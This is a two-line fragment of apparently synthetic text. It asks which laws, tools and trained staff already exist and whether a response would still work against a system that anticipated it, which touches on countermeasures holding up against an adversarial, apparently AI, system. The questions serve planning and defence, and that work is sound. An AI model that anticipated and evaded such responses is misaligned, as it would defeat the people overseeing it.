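- Which laws, tools and trained staff exist already?
- Would the response still work against a system that anticipated it?
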